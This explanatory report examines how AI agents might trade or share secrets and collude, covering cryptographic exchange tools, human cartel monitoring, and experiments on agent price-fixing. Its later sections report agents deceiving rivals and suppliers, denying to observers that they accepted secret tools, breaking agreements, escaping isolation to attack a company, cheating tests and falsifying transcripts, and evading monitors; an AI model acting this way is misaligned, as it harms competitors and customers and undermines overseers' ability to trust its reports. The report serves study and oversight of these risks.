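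The same thing could happen with the solvent method, which is worth $800,000 to the large manufacturer and $320,000 to the small company that found it. Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is a 10% chance that such a method exists. Searching for one would cost $100,000 and would succeed half the time if one exists. The expected return is 0.1 × 0.5 × $800,000, or $40,000, so the manufacturer wouldn't search. Once it has seen a proof that the method exists, the expected return rises to $400,000, or $300,000 after the cost of searching.

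| | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer can expect without a deal | $0 | $300,000 |
| What the small company can expect without a deal | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| Price that splits the remaining gain evenly | $560,000 | $330,000 |

The small company's prospects halve because it earns nothing if the search succeeds. The proof costs the seller $230,000 even though it reveals nothing about how the method works.

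Campanelli and colleagues noticed a similar problem with bug bounties. A software company that sees proof of a bug can delay its release and avoid expensive damage, even if it never pays to learn what the bug is. They tried to make the buyer pay for the proof itself. The seller publishes a hash and proves that it knows the matching number if there is a bug, and almost certainly doesn't if there isn't. The buyer shouldn't be able to tell from this whether there is a bug. To find out, it locks a payment that the seller can collect only by revealing the number. *WI Is Not Enough* found that the buyer in their version could still learn whether there was a bug without paying.

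### Computing on a secret that nobody can read

In principle, cryptography could let an agent inspect the whole secret without sealed hardware. One way is secure multi-party computation, in which several computers process a divided secret without ever reassembling it. The buyer's agent would run across all of them, and only its decision would come out. Stephenson and colleagues see this as an addition to sealed hardware rather than a replacement, because the computers' operators could still conspire, or refuse to cooperate unless they got a share of the profits.

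Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The buyer could run its agent on the seller's encrypted secret and get an encrypted verdict. But if the seller holds the only key, the buyer must either trust the seller to decrypt the verdict honestly or ask for proof that it did.

With program obfuscation, the traders could put the secret and the inspecting agent into a program that anyone can run without being able to see what's inside. Stephenson and colleagues describe one version, indistinguishability obfuscation, as largely theoretical. Such a program also can't keep a record of past runs, so a buyer could run it repeatedly with different questions unless something outside it, such as a blockchain, limited the number of attempts.

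All this takes particularly heavy computation for language models. The Sudoku proof covered the puzzle's rules and five calculations of a standard hash. Campanelli and colleagues' streamlined version of that hash needs 22,272 logic gates of the kind that takes the most work. By contrast, a model with ten billion parameters does about ten billion multiplications for every word it reads. If encryption slowed it down by a factor of 1,000, an inspection that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours, and in practice the slowdown has often been larger. A buyer might accept that wait for the solvent method but not for a passage of text that costs $10.

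### Comparing the tools

A contingent payment is the best of these tools for a password or a puzzle, because neither side has to trust a particular company or machine. An agent in a well-guarded sealed machine is probably still better for the solvent method, since it can examine the whole method at normal speed.

| Tool | What the traders have to trust | Which secrets it suits | How mature it is |
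|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing keys bit by bit | That the other side doesn't have much faster computers | Swaps of secrets that both sides can recognize | Designed in the 1980s |
| Ordinary escrow | The third party's honesty and discretion | Anything the third party can judge | In everyday use |
| Optimistic exchange | A third party that responds to complaints | Signatures, and data with a reliable description | Detailed protocols since the 1990s |
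| Zero-knowledge contingent payment | The ledger and the proof system | Anything a program can fully check | Demonstrated in 2016, with leaks found later |
| FairSwap | The ledger, and the buyer's ability to complain in time | Large files with a known hash or another simple check | Tested in research software |
| Multi-party computation | That too few operators will conspire | In principle, anything an agent can judge | Usable for small calculations, slow for language models |
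| Computing on encrypted data | The encryption, and whoever decrypts the result | In principle, anything an agent can judge | Usable for small calculations, very slow for language models |
| Program obfuscation | Complex mathematical assumptions | In principle, anything an agent can judge | Largely theoretical |
| Sealed hardware | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine | Anything an agent can judge | On sale, but researchers keep breaking it |

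## How does exchanging information help rivals collude?

Exchanging information helps rivals collude mainly by letting each check that the others are keeping to the deal. Rivals who would otherwise cheat may then find it more profitable to keep prices high. But rivals often have reason to lie to each other, and some human cartels have paid outsiders to collect or check their figures. In a small experiment with AI agents, prices rose much further when both sellers could see each other's past prices. However, agents can also reach high prices without exchanging information, and sharing some kinds of information makes markets work better.

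Rivals can use information to detect cheating on their agreement, as when manufacturers compare their monthly sales. They can also use it to settle on a plan, such as what to charge and who serves which customers. Or they can trade the information itself, as when an agent sells its company's bid price. Levenstein and Suslow explain in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* that a cartel has to agree on terms, stop its members from cheating and keep new competitors out, and that communication helps with all three.

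The disclosure paradox matters mostly when information is being traded. A manufacturer that is keeping to an agreed price wants its rivals to know that and will tell them for free, but it has difficulty getting them to believe it.

### What it takes to deter a cheat

Suppose two manufacturers agree to charge a high price, and each earns 10 a month while both keep to it. A manufacturer that secretly undercuts the other earns 15 that month. If the other notices, the agreement ends for good and each earns 5 a month from then on. As in the earlier example of agents swapping secrets, δ is the value today of a dollar received one period later, and here a period is a month.

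Cheating brings in an extra 5 now. If the other manufacturer always notices, the cheat then loses 5 every month, starting next month, and those losses are worth 5δ/(1 − δ) today. Keeping to the agreement therefore pays if

5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

If the other manufacturer notices only with probability ρ, the expected loss shrinks in proportion:

ρ × 5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ).

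When ρ is a quarter, δ has to be at least 0.8. A cheat that isn't caught can cheat again the next month, but it faces the same choice then, so the threshold doesn't change.

| Chance that the rival notices cheating | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

If an operator has a 30% chance each month of shutting its pricing agent down for good, and the agent cares only about its own future, its δ is at most 0.7. Two such agents couldn't sustain the agreement if cheating had a 25% chance of being noticed, but they could if sharing sales data raised that chance to 50%.

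This is a simple case of the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), where a seller's temptation to cheat depends on what its rival can see. Suppose Firm A always notices cheating and Firm B notices only a quarter of the time. Firm B will keep to the agreement if its δ is at least 0.5, but Firm A's must be at least 0.8, because it can usually cheat without Firm B noticing. Firm A may therefore gain by opening its books to Firm B, even if Firm B shares nothing in return.

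The model assumes that nobody ever mistakes honest behaviour for cheating. In practice, a manufacturer that loses customers may not know whether its rival cut prices or customers simply bought less. If such a mistake has a 5% chance each month of ending an agreement that nobody has broken, the 0.8 threshold rises to about 0.87, and the agreement lasts only 20 months on average. Better information can help a cartel by preventing these mistakes as well as by exposing real cheating.

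### Why colluders lie about their sales

In the early 1990s, five makers of lysine, an animal feed additive, formed a worldwide cartel. They negotiated prices privately with industrial customers, so none could easily see the others' prices or sales volumes. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the companies dealt with this.

The companies first had to agree on a plan. Two of them wanted each company to have its own territory, but the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) persuaded the others to adopt sales quotas instead. In July 1992 they also agreed to raise the price to $1.05 a pound by the end of September and $1.20 by the end of December.

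Each company reported its sales to Kanji Mimoto, an employee of Ajinomoto, the largest member, so the cartel could check that members kept to their quotas. He prepared monthly scorecards, which the cartel handed out at its quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. This gave every company a reason to under-report its sales. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors. Another member, Cheil, later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures.

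Colluders may have a reason to lie in the opposite direction while they are still negotiating. A similar cartel in citric acid based its quotas on each company's average sales over the previous three years. Each company would therefore want to exaggerate its past sales to get a bigger quota, then understate its current sales to avoid paying for exceeding that quota.

Harrington and Skrzypacz show how a cartel could still get honest reports. In their model, each company pays a fixed amount, z, for every unit it reports selling, and the other companies share the payment. With n companies, winning a sale from another member costs z, plus the share of the other company's payment that the winner would otherwise have received. That comes to

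nz/(n − 1).

With five companies and a payment of $100 a ton, each ton a company wins from another member costs it an extra $125, so it gains less from undercutting. But if it hides the sale, it saves the $100 payment.

The cartel can discourage underreporting, without working out who lied, by becoming more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 million more if the cartel survives than if it collapses. If each missing ton raises the chance of collapse by 0.01 percentage points, hiding a ton costs the company $100 on average, which cancels what it saves. If the chance rises faster than that, the company does better to report honestly.

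Honest companies also pay for this arrangement. If customers happen to buy 1,000 tons less than the most they might have bought, the cartel faces a 10% chance of collapse even though everyone told the truth. The scheme therefore works only if demand is fairly predictable. In one version of the model, where every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, patient companies can sustain it if

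maximum demand / minimum demand < n/(n − 2).

For three companies, maximum demand can be up to three times the minimum. For five, as in the lysine cartel, it has to be less than about 1.67 times the minimum. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is realistic for commodities, because companies can anticipate most changes in demand.

The model shows that such a scheme could have kept members honest, but not that any cartel reasoned this way. Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge that cartels' records rarely show what would have caused a collapse. There is better evidence that self-reporting often worked. A later comparison with real sales confirmed the figures that members of a carbonless paper cartel had exchanged at a meeting, and members of the citric acid cartel produced very nearly what they had agreed to.

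Under-reporting is also harder to disprove than over-reporting, because an invoice can prove that a company made a sale but not that it made no others. Cryptography doesn't remove this difficulty for AI agents. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a reported total matches a set of signed invoices, but it couldn't show that the set is complete.

### How the Sugar Institute shared figures

In 1928, almost all American cane sugar refiners formed a trade association called the Sugar Institute. According to *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999), it supported collusion indirectly, by banning secret discounts and collecting information that would help refiners notice when rivals gave them. The Institute never fixed prices or set quotas.

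Each refiner sent the Institute its production and delivery figures. The staff replaced the refiners' names with code letters, added up the figures and sent back the totals. If a refiner's share of all deliveries fell from its usual 7% to 5%, it could suspect that someone was offering discounts, though it couldn't tell who. Within a year, the industry's Lerner index had doubled. The index measures the gap between the price and the cost of producing one more unit, as a share of the price. The Institute was doing several things at once, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the shared figures.

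The Institute also hoped to prevent price wars that started by mistake. In March 1929 the head of C&H, a large Californian refiner that hadn't yet joined, suspected his company had sold less than its fair share. He planned to investigate, and to cut his price if he was right. The Institute's secretary argued that complete sales figures would rule out any "imaginary grievance".

But the largest refiner, with about a quarter of the market, refused to share its sales figures, and several others then stopped sharing theirs. Genesove and Mullin suggest that the biggest companies had the least to gain, because they could already learn a lot about the market from their own figures, and their competitors would have learned even more from them. Detailed sales figures might also have helped a cheating refiner decide which region to target.

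The Institute tried sending sales totals only to refiners that contributed, but it gave up when only four southern refiners were still reporting by May 1930. Totals reveal more about each company's sales as fewer companies contribute. If only two contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn exactly what the other sold.

Resale is another reason to restrict the totals to contributors. Genesove and Mullin point out that a company outside such an arrangement could buy the information from one inside it. If that were easy, few companies would join, and there would soon be little information to buy.

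Refiners rarely seem to have lied. Genesove and Mullin found only one apparent case of deliberate misreporting, which involved orders from the grocery chain A&P. Two refiners had told the Institute that A&P had given delivery instructions for its orders, when A&P had sent only dummy instructions that it meant to cancel. Another refiner, National, threatened to stop sending its figures, but agreed a week later to continue if everyone reported honestly.

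Lying was risky for refiners because a false report had to fit with what brokers and customers knew, and with public records of raw sugar imports. The Institute never audited refiners' production or sales reports, but the possibility of an audit may also have discouraged lying. Agents that exchange secret plans or forecasts would have fewer outside sources to check that information against.

### Trusting an outsider with everyone's figures

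AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, served two European cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. One ran from 1987 to 2000 and the other from 1991 to 2000. PYMNTS's *Brussels Court of Justice Rules Against Cartel Facilitators* reports that the manufacturers paid AC-Treuhand to organise regular meetings at its Zurich offices. The consultancy also collected and supplied sales data, and monitored whether members kept to their agreements. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU's Highest Court Confirms Liability of Cartel Facilitators* (2015), its services included visiting participants to audit the figures they had reported. The court held it liable even though it didn't sell stabilisers.

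A firm like this handles information much as an escrow agent handles money. Members may not want their rivals to see their customer lists and invoices, but each wants to know that the others are telling the truth. They can show everything to this outsider, which checks it and passes on only what they have agreed to share. Unlike an ordinary escrow agent, the firm doesn't have to swap one item for another, but members need it to be accurate and discreet.

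Software could take over part of this job. Sealed hardware could receive encrypted reports, release the total and delete the rest. Multi-party computation could do the same without sealed hardware, since adding up five sales figures takes much less computation than running a language model. Either method would protect the figures from a dishonest intermediary, but neither would prevent Ajinomoto from underreporting its sales by 3,500 tons. To prevent that, the cartel would still need an auditor or some link between the program and each company's real sales.

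The cartel members also had to trust AC-Treuhand with evidence against them. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015), even AC-Treuhand's service contract with the manufacturers was an illegal agreement. A program that deleted its inputs might leave investigators less to find than a consultancy with an office, employees and invoices.

### What happened when AI agents could see each other's prices

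Keppo and colleagues tested their model with pairs of AI agents that repeatedly set prices for competing products. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model now well behind the best ones. In each round, an agent saw its own past prices, sales and profits, chose a new price and wrote a plan for later rounds. A run ended when the agents' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

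In the main comparison, both agents had instructions to value future profits highly (δ was 0.95). When each could see the other's past prices, they settled at an average of $1.80, which was 22% above the competitive price of $1.47 and not far below the $1.92 a monopolist would charge. When only one agent could see the other's past prices, the average was $1.58, or 7% above the competitive price.

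In one example that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent with less information kept its price at $1.60. The other agent briefly tried a higher price, got no response and eventually settled at $1.55. This fits the idea that an agent will undercut a rival that can't see what it is doing. But the less informed agent may just have been cautious, and might have responded to an invitation to raise prices if it had noticed one.

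Patience also affected prices, as the model predicts. Two agents told to care only about immediate profit charged the competitive price, and a patient agent paired with an impatient one raised prices by 10%.

There were only ten runs of each kind. The difference between 22% and 7% was still much larger than the variation between runs, so it probably wasn't luck. The bigger question is whether other models would behave the same way. Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, using five runs of each kind:

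| Average price above the competitive level | Both agents saw the other's prices | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 22% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57% | 42% |

Unequal information lowered prices by 15 percentage points in both cases, which removed about two-thirds of the increase for the DeepSeek agents but only about a quarter for the GPT-5-mini agents. The GPT-5-mini agents also charged more than a monopolist would, so they would have earned more by lowering their prices. They may have been avoiding low prices without working out how to maximize their profits. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents with equal information to avoid collusion, the agents priced 29% below the competitive level, so seeing each other's prices didn't force them to collude.

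The experiment didn't test what happens when neither agent can see the other's prices. It therefore can't show whether prices fell because one agent lacked information or because the two agents had different information. If the difference caused the fall, hiding each agent's prices from the other might push prices back up.

The researchers also supplied the price histories, so the agents couldn't lie about their prices, refuse to share them or ask for something in return. The experiment is therefore evidence that agents can use accurate information to keep prices high, but it didn't test whether they would choose to share secrets.

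### When exchange isn't needed, or isn't harmful

The two agents that raised prices by 22% never messaged each other. If prices are already public, as they are in many online shops, rivals may have all the information they need to collude. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews other experiments in which independent pricing programs reached high prices in repeated games. It also cites evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

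Some explanations for collusion between programs involve mistakes in learning rather than catching cheats. A program that learns by trial and error may stop experimenting before it discovers that a lower price would earn more. A trading program may try an aggressive strategy, lose money through bad luck and never try it again. If all the programs in a market learn the same mistaken lesson, they can end up acting like a cartel without any threat of punishment. Preventing them from exchanging information might then do little to bring prices down.

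Information exchange probably helps rivals collude most where prices and sales are private, as they were for lysine. It would also help more with sealed bids than with petrol, because petrol station owners can see their competitors' prices from the road.

Honest companies have good reasons to share information too. Suppose two refiners each estimate next month's demand for sugar, and their estimates are typically off by 10%. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates will be off by about 7%. Both refiners can then plan production better and waste less money on unsold stock, which may also benefit customers. Some refiners testified that they joined the Sugar Institute partly to get reliable statistics, and the vice president of one used the statistics to judge how well his company was doing.

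Genesove and Mullin think collusion was the Sugar Institute's main purpose, but they don't rule out that its figures also made the industry more efficient. Companies that only want to forecast demand can usually use totals, but a cartel needs each company's figures to identify which one is cheating. Sharing only totals is therefore less likely to help companies collude, though even the Institute's totals could help a refiner notice that someone was secretly cutting prices.

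## Do AI agents share secrets to gain at others' expense?

In games and simulated markets, AI agents often share secrets with an ally at everyone else's expense. In one experiment, ten of twelve models almost always accepted a secret tool, even when told it was unfair. Small models with a secret channel revealed their cards in most of their messages. Agents running competing businesses were much less reliable partners. They agreed on prices and then undercut each other, and one sent its rivals to expensive suppliers. But none of these experiments required an agent to sell a secret to someone who might not pay.

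### Which agents accept a secret channel?

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) explained a four-player game to an AI agent and then offered it one of two secret tools. One was a private channel to another player. The other gave two players secret advice, such as never to challenge each other. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty.

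Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted when a neutral description left out the unfairness and the talk of fighting other players. Zeng and Rudzicz also tested four newer models:

| How often the model accepted | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Advice, called unfair | Advice, neutral wording |
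|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the original models | 100% | 100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The original twelve models also received four other versions of the offer. One left out the word "unfair", and another left out the statement that the tool came from the game's designer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the secret advice 86% of the time without the word "unfair". The third version raised ethical concerns, which cut acceptance to 16% or less in all eight larger models, though three of the four small ones still accepted more than half the time. The fourth warned of penalties, and most of the larger models refused it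 every time.

These refusals wouldn't offer much protection, because someone supplying a tool for collusion has no reason to call it unfair. The two models that had refused did not accept every tool that was described neutrally. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered them harmless tools that every player could use, Qwen2.5-72B always refused and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted at most 37% of the time.

It is debatable whether accepting was wrong, because Liar's Bar, the game used in these offers, is about deception, and an agent might reasonably treat a tool from the game's designer as part of the rules. Most models accepted about as often when the offer didn't mention the designer, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. When the researchers stopped telling GPT-4.1 to maximize its survival and points, it accepted the secret advice only 14% of the time but still always accepted the channel.

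An agent also needs a willing partner. When GPT-4.1 accepted an offer of secret advice, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of these offers led to an alliance.

Some of the newer models later denied having accepted. Zeng and Rudzicz asked models that had accepted a neutrally worded offer to report whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 reports, the model said it hadn't, and in 65 of those it had also chosen to keep the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time when told that the observer would see only its report. It usually denied accepting fair tools then too, so it wasn't specifically hiding misconduct. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes denied accepting secret tools but never fair ones, and Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting either kind.

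### What allies told each other

Only four small open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, played full games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, a player puts down one to three cards and claims that they all match the round's target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong risks elimination. A player's hand is a valuable secret because anyone who knows it can tell when the player is bluffing.

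Two players with the private channel exchanged 1,869 messages over 31 games. Of these, 79.6% revealed the sender's cards, 73.7% promised not to challenge the partner and 73.6% named an opponent to target. The allies' rate of challenging fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. The other players averaged 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 at the same stage of games without the tool.

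The allies took a risk by revealing their cards, since a partner could earn two points by challenging a bluff. But they played dozens of games together, so each had a reason to keep the other's trust.

The 79.6% figure doesn't show that players reported their cards correctly, because Zeng and Rudzicz counted messages by searching for typical phrases. In one message they quote, a player claims to hold three aces, a queen and a joker. That hand is impossible under the rules, which give every player exactly two of the target card, two other cards and a joker. The sender was probably confused rather than lying, but a buyer would still have paid for false information.

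In the second game, Cleanup, players collect apples, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can briefly freeze each other. After two players got the private channel, their average score fell from 6.8 to 5.9, while the other players' average fell from 5.5 to 0.3, so the allies mainly gained relative to their victims.

In both games, the experimenters gave the agents the secret channel and explained what it was for, so the results show how agents use such a channel but not whether they would look for one.

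### Cartels in a simulated auction

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a less suggestive setting. Three buyers and three sellers, all AI agents, traded for eight rounds in a sealed-bid auction. Their instructions were to maximize profit. They could message each other, but nobody told them to do so or suggested what to write.

Agents running on each of the thirteen models sometimes used the channel to fix prices. Some sellers agreed on minimum prices, and others took turns winning. Another model, o3, read the records and rated how illegal each agent's conduct was, from 0 to 10. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%.

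Sellers also shared private information to support these plans. One running on o3 told the others that a particular buyer was still bidding 93, and suggested asking prices to exploit this. Others revealed their own costs. The sellers asked for no payment, because the information was useful to them only if their rivals acted on it.

The percentages are a rough guide at best, and they describe models from 2025. A single model, itself one of those tested, assigned the scores, and an agent could score high for its proposals whether or not prices rose. Some of the "collusion" was a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price, which is an ordinary sale in most markets but here bypassed the sealed auction. The agents' instructions described them as execution algorithms and left risk checks to another system, which may have made them less cautious about the law.

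### Rivals who break their promises

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has tested newer models in a simulated vending machine business. Its *Vending-Bench 2* scores a model on how much money it has after a simulated year. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organized a cartel there. Claude persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, an unofficial site that summarized the findings. Futurism adds that Claude deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. So Claude shared its pricing plans, which helped only if rivals followed them, but misled rivals about suppliers when the truth would have helped them compete.

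Later models have varied a lot in how much they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than double.

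In the next published contest, agents cheated their partners. The models were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that it charged $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent profit on each drink for a chance to take most of the other sellers' customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one. Opus 5 had recognized at one point that price-fixing might violate US antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance.

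In September, three newer models didn't collude in any of the four Arena games covered in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), though four games are too few to show that they never would. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. An agent that sold secrets to a buyer like that would have the same problem, and it couldn't take the information back.

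### Does talk of collusion lead to action?

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents wrote separately from what they did. Teams of agents worked together on tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients, discussing their plans before acting. In the main test, two of the agents also had a secret channel.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. To measure collusion in the agents' actions, they calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage was the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. For example, if each agent in the pair could have earned 1 more point and each of the others 3 more, the pair's advantage was 2.

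| Models affected, out of 19 | No instruction to collude | Told to maximize the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

When agents aren't told to collude, the channel's effect on their actions is unclear. The first row counts any increase, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 of 19 would go up about a third of the time. Two agents with an extra channel can also coordinate better without meaning any harm. In one quoted message, an agent claims a task and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of more communication.

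When instructed to favour the pair, 15 of the 19 models talked of collusion and all but four gained an advantage, so at least 11 did both. But models with higher collusion ratings didn't gain more, and the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.14. Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude and then often choose harmless actions.

Some of these agents probably tried to collude but failed, rather than changing their minds. In the hospital task, pairs from ordinary departments had little control over the outcome, while pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources were much more successful. In the software task, colluding agents sometimes all chose the job that suited them best and got in each other's way. An agent that obtains a secret may have similar trouble using it.

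### Giving to allies, selling to strangers

In these studies, agents that shared accurate information mostly gave it to someone whose success also helped them. The disclosure paradox hardly matters between such allies, because the sender has little reason to give false information and doesn't need payment if it gains from how its ally uses the secret.

Suppose giving away a secret costs the sender c and is worth b to the receiver, and the sender values each dollar the receiver gains as much as w dollars of its own. It should give the secret away for free if

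wb > c, which means w > c/b.

If b is 10 and c is 3, sharing is worthwhile only when w is above 0.3. Agents working for the same goal have a w of 1, so they should share any information that helps the receiver more than it hurts the sender. For a stranger, w is zero, so the sender will want payment, which the paradox makes hard to arrange. For a direct competitor, w can be negative, and the sender may then gain more from giving a false tip than from staying silent. That would explain why Claude Opus 4.6 sent its rivals to expensive suppliers.

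Copies of one model might cooperate readily, but they don't necessarily share interests if they work for competing companies. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers on a public wiki. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, by contrast, paired sellers running on the same model charged prices fairly close to the competitive level when only one could see the other's prices.

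The paradox is therefore a much weaker safeguard against agents that share a goal than against agents of rival companies. It also restrains only agents that notice the danger. Bottazzi and Park found that some models disclose a great deal even when warned that messages might leak.

### How to test a sale

A direct test would give a seller's agent a valuable secret and let it trade with a buyer's agent that could cheat. The secret could be a code that, if used, earns the buyer 10 points and costs the seller 3. The seller would have a working code in only a quarter of the rounds but could send a fake in any of them. A buyer who couldn't check the code would then pay at most 2.5 points, its average value, which is less than the 3 points a seller with a working code would need to break even.

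The researchers could compare four arrangements:

| Relationship | How payment works | What the incentives predict |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, scored on its total | No payment needed | The seller gives the code away |
| Strangers who meet once | The buyer decides whether to pay after seeing the code | No sale |
| Strangers who meet once | A program pays only if the code works | A sale for between 3 and 10 points |
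| Strangers who expect to meet often | The buyer decides whether to pay after seeing the code | Sales, if both value future trades enough |

Each code should be a seeded secret, a harmless, unique piece of information whose appearance elsewhere shows that someone passed it on. The researchers could then detect a transfer even if neither agent mentioned it. In half the runs, the seller's principal would forbid the sale, to test whether the agents would trade covertly. The instructions should describe the channel neutrally, since several models in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment refused a secret tool under the standard wording but accepted it under the neutral wording.

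About 62 pairs of agents in each arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sales from 10% to 30%. If strangers traded freely without enforcement, the disclosure paradox would be a poor safeguard in practice. If they traded only when a program guaranteed payment, giving agents access to escrow could make covert trade more likely. If they refused a forbidden sale even with guaranteed payment, something other than the paradox, such as their training, would be holding them back.

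## What would a covert information market reveal to an overseer?

A covert information market would probably give an overseer many more clues than a single leak between friendly agents, because strangers have to find each other, prove that their secrets are genuine and arrange payment. The best evidence is that one agent's actions depend on something only another agent should know, and an overseer can test for this by planting harmless secrets and watching where they turn up. Detectors that read agents' messages or look inside the models are less reliable than some published results suggest, and if covert trades are rare, most of their alerts will be false.

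### What each step of a trade leaves behind

Suppose a company's agent wants to sell details of next week's bid to a rival's agent it has never dealt with. Each step of the sale tends to leave a record, but an agent helping an ally can skip most of those steps.

| Step | Likely record of a sale between strangers | Likely record of a favour between allies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | Messages to unfamiliar agents | None |
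| Proving quality | Samples, proofs, attestation requests | None |
| Paying | A transfer, a deposit in an escrow contract, or an unexplained favour | None |
| Delivering | A message, shared file or tool call | The same |
| Using the secret | Changed behaviour | The same |
| Punishing a cheat | A complaint, a refund claim, or a sudden end to dealings | Usually none |

Suppose an overseer has a 5% chance of noticing each step. A favour between allies has two steps, so the chance of discovery is about 10%. If two strangers find each other once and then make ten trades, they take 41 steps, because each trade involves a proof, a payment, a delivery and a use of the secret. Their chance of discovery is 88%. Part of the difference comes from repetition, since ten favours between allies would have a 64% chance of discovery. The calculation assumes that the overseer has a separate chance of noticing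 each step. If every step goes through a channel that the overseer can't see, the number of steps hardly matters.

Payments and deposits are probably the easiest records to check. A company can compare its agent's spending with its approved purchases, and a deposit on a public ledger remains after the agent is gone. An attestation request is suspicious if the agent has no approved confidential deal. First contact is harder to spot. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents could recognize willing partners during ordinary public discussions, often without alerting monitors that could read the whole conversation.

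Changed behaviour is the one record that even allies can't easily avoid leaving. In Zeng and Rudzicz's card game, for example, anyone keeping score could have seen that the allies made far fewer challenges than before.

A case from July 2026 shows how much evidence agents can leave. OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a record of more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were cooperating rather than trading; they mostly shared ways to cheat on their tests, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

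The agents also tried to tamper with the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined were partly false. The falsifications it noticed were small tests, and the preparations for them were still visible, but it couldn't rule out having missed better ones. The investigators also had too much to read, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A covert market could therefore leave plenty of evidence that nobody examines.

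OpenAI ran all of those agents and could hand over their transcripts. Few overseers will have that much access. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation controls from shared platforms with common rules, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A company selling through a shared marketplace can inspect its own agent, but not the rival's agent that may have bought information about its bid. The marketplace may see both agents' messages and payments, but not their private instructions.

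### Does one agent's action depend on another's secret?

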